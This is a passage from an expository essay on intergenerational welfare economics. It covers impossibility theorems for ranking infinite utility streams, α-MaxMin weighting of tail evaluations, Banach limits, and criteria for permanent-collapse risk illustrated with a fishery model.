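2. Take any number q greater than p. Infinitely many fractions lie between p and q, so u(q) has all the good periods of u(p) and infinitely many more.
3. The stream u⁺(p) has only one good period more than u(p). If that period is bad in u(q), swap it with one of the periods that are good in u(q) but not in u⁺(p). By finite anonymity, the swap changes nothing. All the good periods are now good in u(q) as well, and u(q) has others besides, so the Pareto condition gives u(q) the higher value.
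4. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap.
5. Each gap contains a fraction. But fractions can form a list and the real numbers cannot, so there are too few fractions for all the gaps.

Every numerical criterion therefore violates one of the two conditions. The discounted sum violates finite anonymity, and the long-run average violates the Pareto condition.

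### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

A ranking need not use numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both finite anonymity and the Pareto condition, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice.

One way to construct such a ranking starts from catching-up, which ranks one stream at least as high as another if the first is level or ahead at all but finitely many dates. To rank the doubling-block stream against steady, we would have to decide whether the dates at which the doubling-block stream leads matter more than those at which it trails. We would need a similar decision for every other way of splitting the dates in two. The decisions must also be consistent. If leading on one set of dates is enough to rank higher, and so is leading on another, then leading on the dates common to both must also be enough, or the ranking could contain a cycle.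 The axiom of choice guarantees that a consistent set of decisions exists, but gives no way to find one.

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that every method would have this problem, and William Zame in 2007 and Lauwers in 2010 proved the conjecture in different ways. Lauwers's result requires only two welfare levels and a Pareto condition that applies when infinitely many generations gain. Any ranking that satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity either leaves some streams unranked or has no explicit description.

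Lauwers's proof resembles the one for Chichilnisky's tail term. It shows that any complete ranking of this kind would yield a non-Ramsey set, which is impossible to construct explicitly. Here, a non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of dates such that every infinite set of dates has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it.

Lauwers contrasts this with Brouwer's theorem that certain functions have a fixed point. Mathematicians proved that the point exists and later found methods for locating it, but no method can construct the ranking that Svensson proved exists. He concludes that the proof contributes almost nothing to the debate about how to rank streams. Only explicit criteria are relevant to that debate, so a planner can have at most two of completeness, equal treatment and Pareto.

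This applies to finite anonymity but not to every idea of fairness. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, study principles that favour narrowing the gap between two generations. Under one of them, *Strong Equity*, a stream becomes better if a worse-off generation gains and a better-off one loses but remains ahead. If there are only finitely many welfare levels, they can write down a complete ranking that satisfies both Strong Equity and Pareto.

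Their ranking starts with the lowest welfare level and goes through the generations by date. It prefers the stream in which a generation is first above that level while the same generation in the other stream is not. If there is no such generation, the ranking moves to the next level. It therefore puts (0.6, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0, ...) above (0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0, ...), which violates finite anonymity. Even this compromise fails when welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, because any complete ranking that satisfies Strong Equity and never places a stream lower when generations gain would again yield a non-Ramsey set.

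### Counting generations below a threshold

The remaining option is to keep equal treatment and completeness but weaken Pareto. The long-run average does this, but it stays the same when only a finite group of generations gains or loses. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra showed that a more sensitive numerical criterion cannot be both stationary and finitely anonymous if the value of constant streams changes smoothly over some range. They conjectured that this is true even without the smoothness condition.

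Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026), in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, disprove the conjecture with an explicit criterion that even satisfies strong anonymity. They list all fractions between 0 and 1 as thresholds, starting with 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4, 1/4, 1/5. For each threshold, they count the generations below it, which may be infinite in number. To compare two streams, they find the first threshold where the counts differ and rank the stream with the lower count higher.

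| Stream | Below 1/2 | Below 1/3 | Below 2/3 | Below 3/4 | Below 1/4 | Below 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Sacrifice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating, mostly good, mostly bad | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| Decline | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The steady stream ranks first and the sacrifice stream second, both based on the number of those living below 1/2. The three fluctuating streams tie with one another and rank above decline, because nobody in them lives below 1/5.

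The ranking satisfies strong anonymity because reordering a stream leaves every count unchanged. It is also stationary. Dropping a first period that two streams share lowers each finite count by one if that period is below the threshold and otherwise changes neither, while infinite counts stay infinite. If one generation in the steady stream falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the count at any threshold between those levels rises from 0 to 1, and the stream becomes worse.

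The criterion turns the counts into one number by using the first count to pick an interval, the second to pick a smaller interval inside it, and so on, until only a point remains. Steady has a value of about −0.29, sacrifice −0.50 and the other four about −0.86. These numbers only rank the streams, so the distances between them have no meaning.

The order of the thresholds is arbitrary. Dubey and colleagues use one particular list, but their proof would work with any list that contains each fraction once. If 2/3 comes first, steady has infinitely many generations below the threshold and sacrifice has only 100, so sacrifice ranks higher. More generally, the ranking depends only on the first threshold on the list that is above 0.3 and at most 0.9. Steady ranks higher if that threshold is at most 0.6, and sacrifice ranks higher if it is above 0.6.

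The axioms therefore leave open whether a hundred generations should live in hardship so that all later ones can have 0.9 instead of 0.6. A planner could defend putting 1/2 first by treating it as a poverty line, but would still need reasons for the whole list, since any later threshold may determine the ranking of streams that tie on the earlier ones.

Whichever threshold comes first also has absolute priority. If 1/2 is first on the list, a constant stream of 0.5 ranks above a stream in which the first generation lives at 0.49 and all the others at 1.0. One generation's shortfall of 0.01 outweighs a gain of 0.5 for everyone else. The value of a constant stream jumps at every threshold, so Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra's theorem does not apply to the criterion.

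Strongly anonymous utilitarianism, which Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber characterised, satisfies a continuity condition and so avoids these jumps. Under both criteria, a stream improves whenever a generation below the stream's liminf gains.

### How much a partial ranking can still settle

A planner who requires both equal treatment and Pareto has to leave some pairs of streams unranked. Finite anonymity and Pareto alone support only the *Suppes–Sen principle*, which ranks one stream at least as high as another if, after finitely many swaps, it is at least as good in every period.

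Goodman and Lederman ask how much we can rank without using dates arbitrarily. Their fairness condition is permutation invariance, meaning that reordering two streams in the same way leaves their ranking unchanged. Under this condition, the mostly good and mostly bad streams can only tie or go unranked. An argument they credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell shows that, given Pareto, the two cannot tie, so they must go unranked.

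1. Suppose they tie. Lower the mostly bad stream's period 1 from 1.0 to 0.2. By the Pareto condition, the result is worse than the mostly bad stream and so worse than the mostly good one.
2. Exchange periods 2, 4, 8, ... with all the periods that are not powers of 2. This turns the lowered stream into the mostly good stream and the mostly good stream into the lowered one.
3. By permutation invariance, the mostly good stream must now also rank below the lowered one, which is a contradiction.

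One candidate, which Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne studied in 2004, adds up the period-by-period differences between two streams. It ranks the streams if the sum is the same, or grows to infinity, whatever order the differences are added in. When streams have only finitely many welfare levels, as the test streams do, it can rank two streams only if one of them is worse than the other in at most finitely many periods.

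Goodman and Lederman prove that, for such streams, no ranking that satisfies Pareto, permutation invariance and *quasi-independence* can compare any additional pairs. Quasi-independence requires that mixing two streams with a third in equal proportions never overturns their ranking. They note that this condition excludes some egalitarian views. Without it, a ranking that satisfies the other two conditions could compare more pairs.

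The six test streams form 15 pairs.

| Partial ranking | Pairs ranked | Comparisons it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Suppes–Sen principle | 4 | Mostly good over alternating; all three fluctuating streams over decline |
| Sum of differences | 7 | Sacrifice over steady; steady and sacrifice over decline |
| Overtaking | 14 | Every other pair except steady and alternating |
| Catching-up | 15 | Steady over alternating |

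The sum of differences ranks decline last and sacrifice above steady without using a discount rate or tail weight. It does not rank most pairs that involve a fluctuating stream. Catching-up ranks all six streams, but half of its comparisons depend on the order of the dates.

Even with permutation invariance, whether a partial ranking can compare two futures may depend on how their good and bad periods line up. The mostly good stream ranks above the alternating one because it is worse only in period 1. Its other bad periods fall on even dates, when the alternating stream is also at 0.2. If the alternating stream's good and bad periods were swapped, the mostly good stream would be worse at periods 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the two streams would be unranked.

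## Weighting pessimism against optimism about the tail

The liminf values the alternating stream at 0.2, and the limsup values it at 1.0. A planner who finds both numbers extreme can mix them:

tail value = α × (worst evaluation of the tail) + (1−α) × (best evaluation of the tail).

The *pessimism weight* α, between 0 and 1, multiplies a stream's worst evaluation, and 1 − α multiplies its best. In the simplest version, these evaluations are the liminf and limsup. Steady, decline and sacrifice keep their tail values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9, because each has only one long-run level. The alternating, mostly good and mostly bad streams are all worth 0.2α + 1.0(1−α), or 1 − 0.8α. They rank above sacrifice if α is below 0.125, above steady if α is below 0.5, and above decline at any α.

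### From states of the world to dates

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this formula in 1951 for choices under ignorance, where nobody knows how likely each outcome is. If an action leads to 0.2 in one state of the world and 1.0 in another, his rule values it at 1 − 0.8α. *An α−MaxMin Axiomatisation of Temporally-Biased Multiple Discounts* (Drugeon and Ha-Huy, 2021) recounts how later economists extended the rule to cases where people can narrow the probabilities down to a set. The worst evaluation is then the lowest expected value under any probabilities in the set, and the best is the highest. α describes the decision maker's attitude to the uncertainty that the set represents.

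Drugeon and Ha-Huy replace the states with dates, and the probabilities with the weights that a planner gives to different generations. The mathematics stays almost the same, but α changes meaning. Only one state comes true, so someone who acts under ignorance may escape the bad outcome. In the alternating stream, half of all generations certainly live at 0.2, and α determines how much their low welfare counts against the high welfare of the others.

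Hurwicz's rule also ignores how many states lead to each outcome. That is reasonable under ignorance, because anyone can turn one state into two by describing it in more detail. Ignoring how many dates have each outcome is less reasonable. In the mostly good stream, bad periods become ever rarer, and a planner who knows this has no obvious reason to ignore it.

### Separate rankings for the close and the distant future

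Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2023), in *An α-MaxMin utility representation for close and distant future preferences*, use three rankings, one for the close future, one for the distant future and one that combines them. Their earlier paper, *A Not so Myopic Axiomatization of Discounting* (2018), gives conditions under which a ranking of whole streams splits in this way. The main conditions require that, given any stream and any constant stream, the planner can tell which has the better tail, whatever the opening, and which has the better opening, whatever the tail. With some basic axioms, the value of a stream is then a weighted average of a close value and a distant value. Changing any finite number of periods does not affect the distant value.

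The weights in this average can depend on whether a stream's tail is better or worse than its opening. Suppose the tail gets a weight of 0.3 when it is better and 0.6 when it is worse, so the present weight θ is 0.7 for sacrifice and 0.4 for decline. With β = 0.97, steady is worth 0.60, sacrifice 0.50 and decline 0.44. Each stream gets the lower of its values at θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.7, and this cautious combination ranks steady first. Using a single θ for every stream would rank steady second, behind sacrifice at θ = 0.4 and behind decline at θ = 0.7. If we swap the two weights, each stream gets the higher of its two values and steady ranks last.

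Caution of this kind concerns the balance between the present and the tail, whereas α concerns only how to value the tail itself. If remote gains and remote losses carry the same weight, there is a single θ, and the full criterion is

V(u) = θ × (discounted sum of u) + (1−θ) × [α × (worst tail evaluation) + (1−α) × (best tail evaluation)].

Changing α does not affect how steady, decline and sacrifice rank against each other. For the fluctuating streams, both weights matter. With θ = 0.55, β = 0.97 and the liminf and limsup as the two evaluations, the mostly good stream ranks above steady if α is below 0.94, the alternating stream if α is below 0.49, and the mostly bad stream if α is below 0.06. The discounted sum breaks the tie between the three, but it depends almost entirely on their first 200 periods. A stream that copies the mostly bad one for 300 periods and the mostly good one from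 then on therefore has practically the same value as the mostly bad stream.

The close value can have its own pessimism weight. In the 2021 paper, Drugeon and Ha-Huy let the planner consider a set of discount factors and take a weighted average of the lowest and highest discounted sums. With 0.97 and 0.99 in the set, decline is worth between 0.67 and 0.96, and sacrifice between 0.33 and 0.52, so decline ranks first on close value whatever the pessimism weight.

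### Robust comparisons and the potential to be preferred

The set of admissible weights comes from the planner's ranking. One stream is *robustly* at least as good as another if mixing both with any third stream, in the same proportions, never overturns the order. If a planner uses the liminf and limsup with α = 0.25, the alternating stream is worth 0.8 and ranks above the steady stream. Averaging each with the opposite stream, (1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, ...), turns the alternating stream into a constant 0.6 and the steady stream into (0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, ...), which is worth 0.7. The order reverses, so the original preference was not robust.

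Robust comparisons leave many pairs of streams unranked. Drugeon and Ha-Huy prove that one stream is robustly at least as good as another exactly when every weighting in a set gives it at least as high a value. A stream's worst evaluation is the lowest value that any of these weightings gives it, which is also the highest constant level that the stream robustly equals or beats. Its best evaluation is the highest value that any of them gives it, which is also the lowest constant level that robustly equals or beats the stream.

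When neither stream is robustly better, the 2023 paper compares their "potential" to be preferred, and Drugeon and Ha-Huy distinguish two kinds of potential. Comparisons with constant streams show how two such notions can rank the streams differently. If the planner admits every possible tail measure, the alternating stream robustly equals or beats constant levels only up to 0.2, while the steady stream does so up to 0.6, which favours the steady stream. But a constant level must reach 1.0 to robustly equal the alternating stream and only 0.6 to equal the steady one, which favours the alternating stream.

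The *α-MaxMin* criterion ranks futures by a weighted average of their worst and best evaluations, with weight α on the worst. Setting α = 1 gives the *MaxMin* criterion, which ranks by the worst evaluation alone, and α = 0 gives *MaxMax*, which ranks by the best alone.

Any value between the worst and best evaluations implies some α, but this α could differ from stream to stream. In 2021, Drugeon and Ha-Huy ruled this out with the axiom that moving to a robustly better stream never makes the planner more pessimistic. To prove that α must be the same for every stream, let u and v be two streams whose worst and best evaluations differ.

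1. Add a constant to every period of u, large enough to make the result robustly better than v. (Their welfare scale has no upper bound.)
2. The added constant raises the value of u and both its evaluations by the same amount, so its α stays the same.
3. By the axiom, the α for u is therefore no higher than the α for v.
4. Exchanging u and v gives the reverse, so the two are equal.

Their own parameter is the weight on the best evaluation, so it corresponds to 1−α.

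### Which evaluations of the tail to admit

If every purely finitely additive measure is admissible, the extremes are the liminf and the limsup, because a measure can put all its weight on periods that approach either the lowest or the highest recurring level. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2021) derive these extremes from an axiom of prudence, under which a stream robustly equals or beats a constant level only if it eventually stays at or above that level.

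Another of their axioms leads to a much smaller set. Suppose a stream is robustly at least as good as a constant level b. If we delay it by one period and fill the gap with b, the result must be no better than the original stream but still at least as good as b. Each delay shrinks the stream's advantage over b by 3% under a discounted sum, but cannot shrink it under a tail measure. A delay filled with 0 never raises a stream's value. The same is true of the stream's mirror image, in which 1−u replaces each level u, so a delay never lowers the value either. Shifts in time therefore cannot change the measure's value for a stream, which makes the measure a Banach limit. Drugeon and Ha-Huy call Banach limits the distant future's counterpart of exponential discounting.

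The worst and best evaluations are now limits of averages over long sliding windows. A Banach limit is linear and unchanged by shifts, so it gives a stream the same value as the stream's n-period moving average. That value lies between the lowest and highest n-period averages. As n grows, these bounds converge to the lowest and highest values that Banach limits give the stream.

In the alternating stream, every window of even length averages exactly 0.6. In the mostly good stream, the worst window of 100 periods averages 0.94, the worst window of 1,000 averages 0.99, and the worst average approaches 1.0 as the windows get longer. The mostly bad stream is worth 0.2 for the same reason. Each of these three streams has the same value under every Banach limit, so α has no effect on them.

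The weighting still matters when a stream has both arbitrarily long good stretches and arbitrarily long bad ones. In the doubling-block stream, a window of any length eventually fits inside a block at 1.0 and inside a block at 0.2. The same is true of the stream of lengthening disasters, which is at 1.0 except for ever longer spells at 0.2.

| Stream | All tail measures | All Banach limits | Banach limits within Nakamura's bounds |
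|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 − 0.8α | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mostly good | 1 − 0.8α | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly bad | 1 − 0.8α | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lengthening disasters | 1 − 0.8α | 1 − 0.8α | 1.0 |
| Doubling blocks | 1 − 0.8α | 1 − 0.8α | 0.73 − 0.27α |

The last column admits only Banach limits whose values lie between the lowest and highest levels to which the running average keeps returning. Nakamura notes that Lauwers had characterised this class in the 1990s with a stronger fairness condition, which allows any reordering that moves distant generations by a vanishing proportion of their date. In the stream with lengthening disasters, the disaster that starts at period 2^k lasts k periods, and we can space its bad periods k apart by moving each of them at most about k² periods. The condition allows this because k² becomes a vanishing proportion of 2^k as k grows. The reordered stream has only isolated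 bad periods that are further and further apart, and every Banach limit values it at 1.0. In the doubling-block stream, the blocks are too long relative to their dates for such a reordering to break them up.

A planner could narrow the range further by considering only the levels to which the discounted sum keeps returning as β approaches 1. Nakamura proves that these levels always lie within the bounds of the running average. In each version, the doubling-block stream ranks above steady exactly when α is below 0.5, but the most that α can change its value falls from 0.8 to 0.27 and then to 0.004.

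The 2021 paper describes the distant future using both the delay axiom and the prudence axiom, which are incompatible. Every Banach limit assigns the alternating stream 0.6, so the stream must robustly beat a constant 0.5. Under the prudence axiom it cannot, because it keeps falling to 0.2. Drugeon and Ha-Huy suggest the liminf and limsup as an intuition for Banach limits, since they share every property of Banach limits except linearity. Because of that difference, the alternating stream is valued at 1 − 0.8α when the liminf and limsup are weighted, but at 0.6 under a Banach limit. The article published in 2023 uses Banach limits for the distant future.

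One reason to prefer Banach limits is that the liminf and limsup depend on the length of a period. If we merge each pair of periods in the alternating stream and record the average, the stream becomes a constant 0.6 and α no longer affects its value, while averages over long windows stay the same. This argument would be decisive if each person lived through both periods in a pair. If the periods are separate generations, merging them hides the fact that half of all people live at 0.2, and a planner may deny that other people's good fortune makes up for this. But the planner can express that denial better by averaging a concave function of welfare than by admitting every tail measure, because the average still ranks the mostly good stream above the mostly bad one.

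### What could justify a value of α

Chambers's ordinal invariance allows the liminf and the limsup but no mixture of them, for the same reason that it rules out the average. Anyone who chooses an α strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore treat the sizes of welfare differences as meaningful. The choice of α also depends on the scale, so two planners with the same α can disagree just because they use different scales. If we replace the welfare levels with their square roots, the alternating stream beats the steady one only for α below 0.41, rather than 0.5.

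Sakai's axioms for the liminf and limsup allow every α. His pairwise Hammond condition forces α to be 1, but it already assumes full caution. A symmetry condition gives 0.5 instead: if replacing each value x in every stream with 1 − x should reverse the ranking, the worst and best evaluations must have equal weight. This condition is only as compelling as the view that gains and losses matter equally.

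Critics often object that α expresses a temperament and gives no ethical reason. Its history supports this objection, since Drugeon and Ha-Huy observe that experimental studies often treat α as a simple measure of a person's attitude to ambiguity. Someone optimistic about unknown odds may gamble their own money on that basis, but a planner's optimism does not justify having half of all later generations live at 0.2. Drugeon and Ha-Huy also show that a planner's complete ranking uniquely determines both the set of weightings and α. We can therefore infer the planner's α from the ranking, but that does not justify it.

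*Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues, 2024) offers a different interpretation, deriving the α-MaxMin rule for choice under uncertainty as a weighted combination of the preferences of two selves within the decision maker. For a public decision, two groups of citizens could replace the selves, one judging futures by their worst evaluation and the other by their best. A vote or a negotiation could then set α. The result might be legitimate, but it would not show that either group had judged the future well.

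α also cannot represent a planner's uncertainty about which tail measure is right. A planner could give each measure a probability and take the average, but an average of tail measures is itself a tail measure, so the result would not depend on α. The alternating stream and its opposite add up to 1.2 in every period, so any single tail measure gives them values that add up to 1.2. Combining the liminf and limsup with α = 0.25 gives each stream a value of 0.8, for a total of 1.6, because the planner gives extra weight to the good periods in both streams, although the good periods of one are the bad periods of the other. With α = 0.75, each stream has a value of 0.4, because the planner gives the extra weight to the bad periods.

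Giving extra weight to bad periods can be defended on the familiar ethical ground of priority for the worse off. Giving extra weight to good periods would favour those who already have more, which seems hard to defend. The choice of α is therefore at least partly ethical, and this argument suggests a value of 0.5 or more. At those values, the alternating stream never ranks above the steady one.

Within that range, a planner who admits every tail measure has a good case for full caution, α = 1. If α is 0.9, a constant stream of 0.5 ranks below a stream that is at 0.45 except for 1.0 at periods 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, because the second stream is worth 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.505. Nearly every generation loses 0.05 so that an ever rarer few can gain 0.5. Any α below 1 permits trades like this for a small enough loss. Only α = 1 excludes them, but it also lets ever rarer lows determine the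 value of the mostly good stream.

Full caution lowers valuations less if the planner admits only Banach limits. The mostly good stream is then worth 1.0, and the stream with lengthening disasters is worth 0.2. In the first 20 million periods of the latter, the longest disaster lasts 24 periods and only 300 periods are bad. A disaster of 1,000 periods does not begin until period 2^1000. One could still defend the 0.2 because disasters eventually last for centuries and then millennia. But a planner who uses endless streams to approximate very long finite ones has good reason to keep to Nakamura's bounds, where the stream with lengthening disasters is worth 1.0 at any α and the doubling-block stream is worth 0.47 under full caution.

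## Risk of permanent loss: ranking lotteries over tails

The pessimism weight α affects only the value of streams that keep fluctuating, but many irreversible choices lead to futures that settle, such as a forest surviving or dying out. The liminf, limsup and long-run average of a settled future are equal, so a pessimist and an optimist about tails assign each outcome the same value. They can still disagree about the choice because they don't know which outcome will follow.

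Suppose a policy leads to a value of either 0.9 or 0.1 for ever, while the alternative gives 0.6 for ever. A planner who maximises the expected tail value will choose the policy if the chance of reaching 0.9 is above 62.5%, whichever tail criterion the planner uses. The dispute is then about that probability and about how averse to be to a permanent loss.

### Averaging before or after valuing the tail

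When some of the possible streams fluctuate, the result depends on whether we take the liminf before or after averaging by probability. The *expected liminf* takes the liminf of each possible stream and then averages these values. The *liminf of expected utility* averages the possible welfare levels in each period and then takes the liminf of the resulting stream.

Suppose each period is independently bad (0.2) with probability 0.1 and otherwise good (1.0). With probability one, bad periods keep recurring, so the expected liminf is 0.2. Expected welfare in every period is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.92, so the liminf of expected utility is 0.92. By Fatou's lemma, the expected liminf never exceeds the liminf of expected utility. The two are equal if every possible stream converges.

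Averaging across outcomes before valuing the streams can lead a planner to choose a lottery that is certain to turn out worse by the planner's own standard. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between the alternating stream and its opposite, (1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, ...). Expected welfare is 0.6 in every period, so the liminf of expected utility ranks the toss above a constant 0.5. But both streams have a liminf of 0.2. A planner who values streams by their liminf should therefore value each stream first and then average.

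This order makes the planner surprisingly tolerant of permanent risks, as in the earlier comparison of a single coin toss with repeated tosses. If a single draw makes every period bad with probability 0.1 and every period good otherwise, the expected liminf is 0.92, compared with 0.2 when each period has its own independent draw with the same odds. Yet only the single draw risks leaving every generation at 0.2. The expected long-run average is 0.92 in both cases.

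### Small risks that add up to certain collapse

A constant risk of permanent collapse, however small, makes collapse certain in the end. Even a falling risk can have this effect if it falls too slowly. The table compares three societies that live at 1.0 until they collapse and at 0 afterward. The first period is t = 0, and each period's risk takes effect at the end of that period.

| Risk in period t | Survives 100 periods | Survives 10,000 periods | Never collapses | Discounted sum (β = 0.97) | Tail value |
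|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.0045% | 0% | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1/(t+2) | 1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1/(t+2)² | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The chance of never collapsing is above zero only if the risks of all periods have a finite sum. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... fail this condition because their sum grows without limit. Risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... have a finite sum, and the chance of surviving the first T periods is then (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which falls towards one half as T grows. Nearly all the danger comes early, so a society that survives 100 periods has about a 1% chance of collapsing later.

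*Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) proves the result behind the last column for a broad class of tail criteria, including the liminf and the worst long-run average. If welfare stays at one level until collapse and is 0 afterwards, its expected tail value is that level multiplied by the chance of never collapsing, so how long the society lasts before a collapse makes no difference. Discounting ranks the society with the constant risk first, while the tail criteria rank it last, tied with the one that will probably collapse within two periods.

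Taken literally, the result is too strict. A society at 1.0 with a one-in-a-billion risk per period has a tail value of 0, so it ranks below a perfectly safe society at 0.01. Yet the riskier society would last a billion periods on average, far longer than the Earth is likely to stay habitable.

### Endless populations as limits of finite ones

Khan and Stinchcombe have tried to keep the infinite model close to the large finite populations that it represents. Khan and Stinchcombe (2018), in *Planning for the long run*, require a criterion to respect a kind of dominance between distributions of welfare. In the version from their 2023 article, stream u *asymptotically dominates* stream v if, for every continuous, strictly increasing function f,

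the average of f(u_t) − f(v_t) over the first T periods stays above some positive number once T is large enough.

The function f stretches or compresses the welfare scale, so u must have the better long-run distribution no matter how we measure welfare. This condition ranks 13 of the 15 pairs of test streams. Mostly good comes first, decline comes last, and sacrifice ranks above steady. The condition doesn't rank alternating against steady or sacrifice, because the order depends on how much weight the highs get relative to the lows.

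A group of generations is *null* if its share of the first T generations shrinks to zero as T grows. The bad periods of the mostly good stream are null, and so is any finite group. Khan and Stinchcombe argue that the well-known conflicts between equal treatment and the Pareto condition all involve gains to null groups, and that such gains do not count as improvements in a model of a very large population. Ignoring these gains weakens the Pareto condition, which removes the conflict. They admit that one can be "very uncomfortable" with ignoring the first few generations, especially if one belongs to them.

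Their equity condition is stronger than finite anonymity. With a million generations, an equal-treatment rule must give the same ranking after any reordering, including one that swaps the first half with the second. They require the same of the limit. Even very patient discounting fails this test. With a discount factor of β = 0.99999 and a million periods, the first half carries 99.3% of the weight, so a benefit to those generations counts about 150 times as much as the same benefit to the later half. As the horizon grows, the later half's share of the weight can fall to zero even if β approaches 1, provided it does so slowly enough.

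The equity condition and five further postulates lead to a criterion for lotteries over streams. The planner applies an increasing, concave function φ to each generation's welfare, averages the results over all generations, and then takes the expected value across streams. Formally, the average runs over the first T generations, where T is an infinite whole number as defined in nonstandard analysis. If a stream has no long-run average, its value can depend on which T we choose, so the problem with the doubling-block stream remains.

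The curvature of φ determines how much risk is acceptable when early events fix everything that follows. To accept the gamble between 0.9 and 0.1 instead of a sure 0.6, a planner needs a 62.5% chance of success if φ is linear, 72% if φ is the square root and 94% if φ(x) is −1/x.

The same function also governs inequality between generations, so a single draw that sets all periods at 0.2 or 1.0 is exactly as good as separate draws with the same odds, whatever φ is. Someone who thinks it worse for all generations to lose together could instead take the square root of the average. With even odds, separate draws then give √0.6, or 0.77, and a single draw gives 0.72 in expectation. According to Khan and Stinchcombe's theorem, their six postulates exclude such a criterion, but the square root of the average satisfies all six. Their proof shows that only the distribution of welfare matters, not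 that the value must be an average. The postulates therefore don't determine how much worse a shared, permanent loss is than the same expected number of separate ones.

### A fishery that can be lost for good

Khan and Stinchcombe apply their criterion to a fishery in which each generation chooses a harvest. Harvests up to a safe limit carry no risk of extinction. Above that limit, the risk rises with the excess, slowly at first. Extinction is permanent and reduces welfare to 0.

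To put numbers on the model, let welfare equal the harvest, let the safe limit be 0.6, and let the risk per period be the square of the excess. A planner who discounts and takes an excess of x in every period gets

(0.6 + x) / (1 + k·x²), where k = β/(1−β).

A small excess x raises the harvest in proportion to x but the risk only in proportion to x², so the best excess is above zero for any β below 1.

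| β | Best harvest | Discounted sum | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.625 | 0.613 | 1,600 periods |
| 0.99 | 0.608 | 0.604 | 14,000 periods |
| 0.999 | 0.6008 | 0.6004 | 1.4 million periods |

Each of these plans makes extinction certain and has a tail value of 0, compared with 0.6 for the safe harvest. At β = 0.97, the planner gives up the fishery to gain 0.013 in the discounted sum.

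Khan and Stinchcombe prove that under their criterion, and under six other patient ones, no policy does better than the safe harvest. To raise the average above 0.6, generations would have to exceed the limit by at least some fixed amount again and again, which would make extinction certain. If the excess instead shrinks over time, equalling 1/(t+3) in period t, the fish have a two-thirds chance of surviving for ever. But the harvest then falls back towards 0.6, so the plan's expected tail value is only 0.4.

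The result for harms that are hard to reverse is less clear-cut. In a second model, the world moves between a livable and a crippled state. Each generation can make sacrifices that lower the chance r of falling into the crippled state or raise the chance s of leaving it. Over the long run, the world spends a share s/(r+s) of the time in the livable state.

Suppose welfare is 1.0 in the livable state and 0.2 in the crippled one, and the chances of collapse and recovery are both 1%. The long-run average is 0.6. If each generation in the crippled state gives up 0.05 of welfare to raise the chance of recovery, s, to 4%, the world is livable 80% of the time and the average rises to 0.83. But the liminf falls from 0.2 to 0.15, so a planner who ranks futures by the liminf rejects the sacrifice. Such a planner is also indifferent between all policies in the livable state, because collapse will recur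 whichever policy is chosen.

Khan and Stinchcombe expect a more concave φ to justify more effort to avoid collapse and to recover from it. The example shows that this holds only up to a point. The sacrifice for recovery is worthwhile if φ(x) is −1/x but not if it is −1/x⁴, because the people who must make it are already the worst off. With enough concern for them, the criterion gives the same ranking as the liminf.

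### Checking the results against a finite future

The obvious objection to such results is that humanity will not last forever. If an infinite model stands in for a very large finite one, we can answer the objection by solving the finite problem and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

If the fishery has a known horizon of 1,000 equally weighted periods, the best excess is 1/(2V), where V is the expected total harvest after the current period, unless that would push the harvest above its maximum of 1.0. In the first period V is about 600, so the planner accepts a risk below one in a million. Over the first 900 periods, the total risk is about 0.6%, compared with 44% for the discounting planner with β = 0.97. In the last 100 periods, the equal-weight planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of losing the fish, nearly all of it in the last ten, when few generations remain to suffer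 the loss. Apart from this final stretch, the best policy is close to that of the infinite model.

Other conclusions fail the same check. If the collapse risk of 1/(t+2)² in the earlier example stopped falling after a million periods, when it has reached one in a trillion, the society's tail value would drop from 0.5 to 0. But its chance of surviving the 20 million periods for which the Earth may stay habitable would fall by only about 0.001 percentage points. A planner should trust the preference for a safe harvest, which already appears at 1,000 periods, but not a difference in tail value that appears only after the Earth has become uninhabitable.

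The finite calculation assumes a known last date. Khan and Stinchcombe's 2014 draft also covers a random end. The planner adds up welfare until the end and divides the expected total by the expected number of periods. Each generation's weight is then proportional to the chance that society lasts long enough for it to exist. If the risk of ending is 3% in every period, this is the discounted sum with β = 0.97.

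### Discounting by the chance of extinction

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, defend this kind of discounting as a form of equal treatment. They build on an idea from the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, who asked what an impartial person would choose with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. Such a lottery is impossible with an infinite population, because infinitely many equal chances cannot add up to 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues instead make the chance of becoming each person proportional to the probability that the person's generation will exist. If two generations both exist, their members count equally.

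The weights come from background dangers that people can hardly influence, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the slow brightening of the sun. If σ_t is the chance of surviving until generation t, a planner maximises the expected value of

σ0 × (total welfare of generation 0) + σ1 × (total welfare of generation 1) + ...

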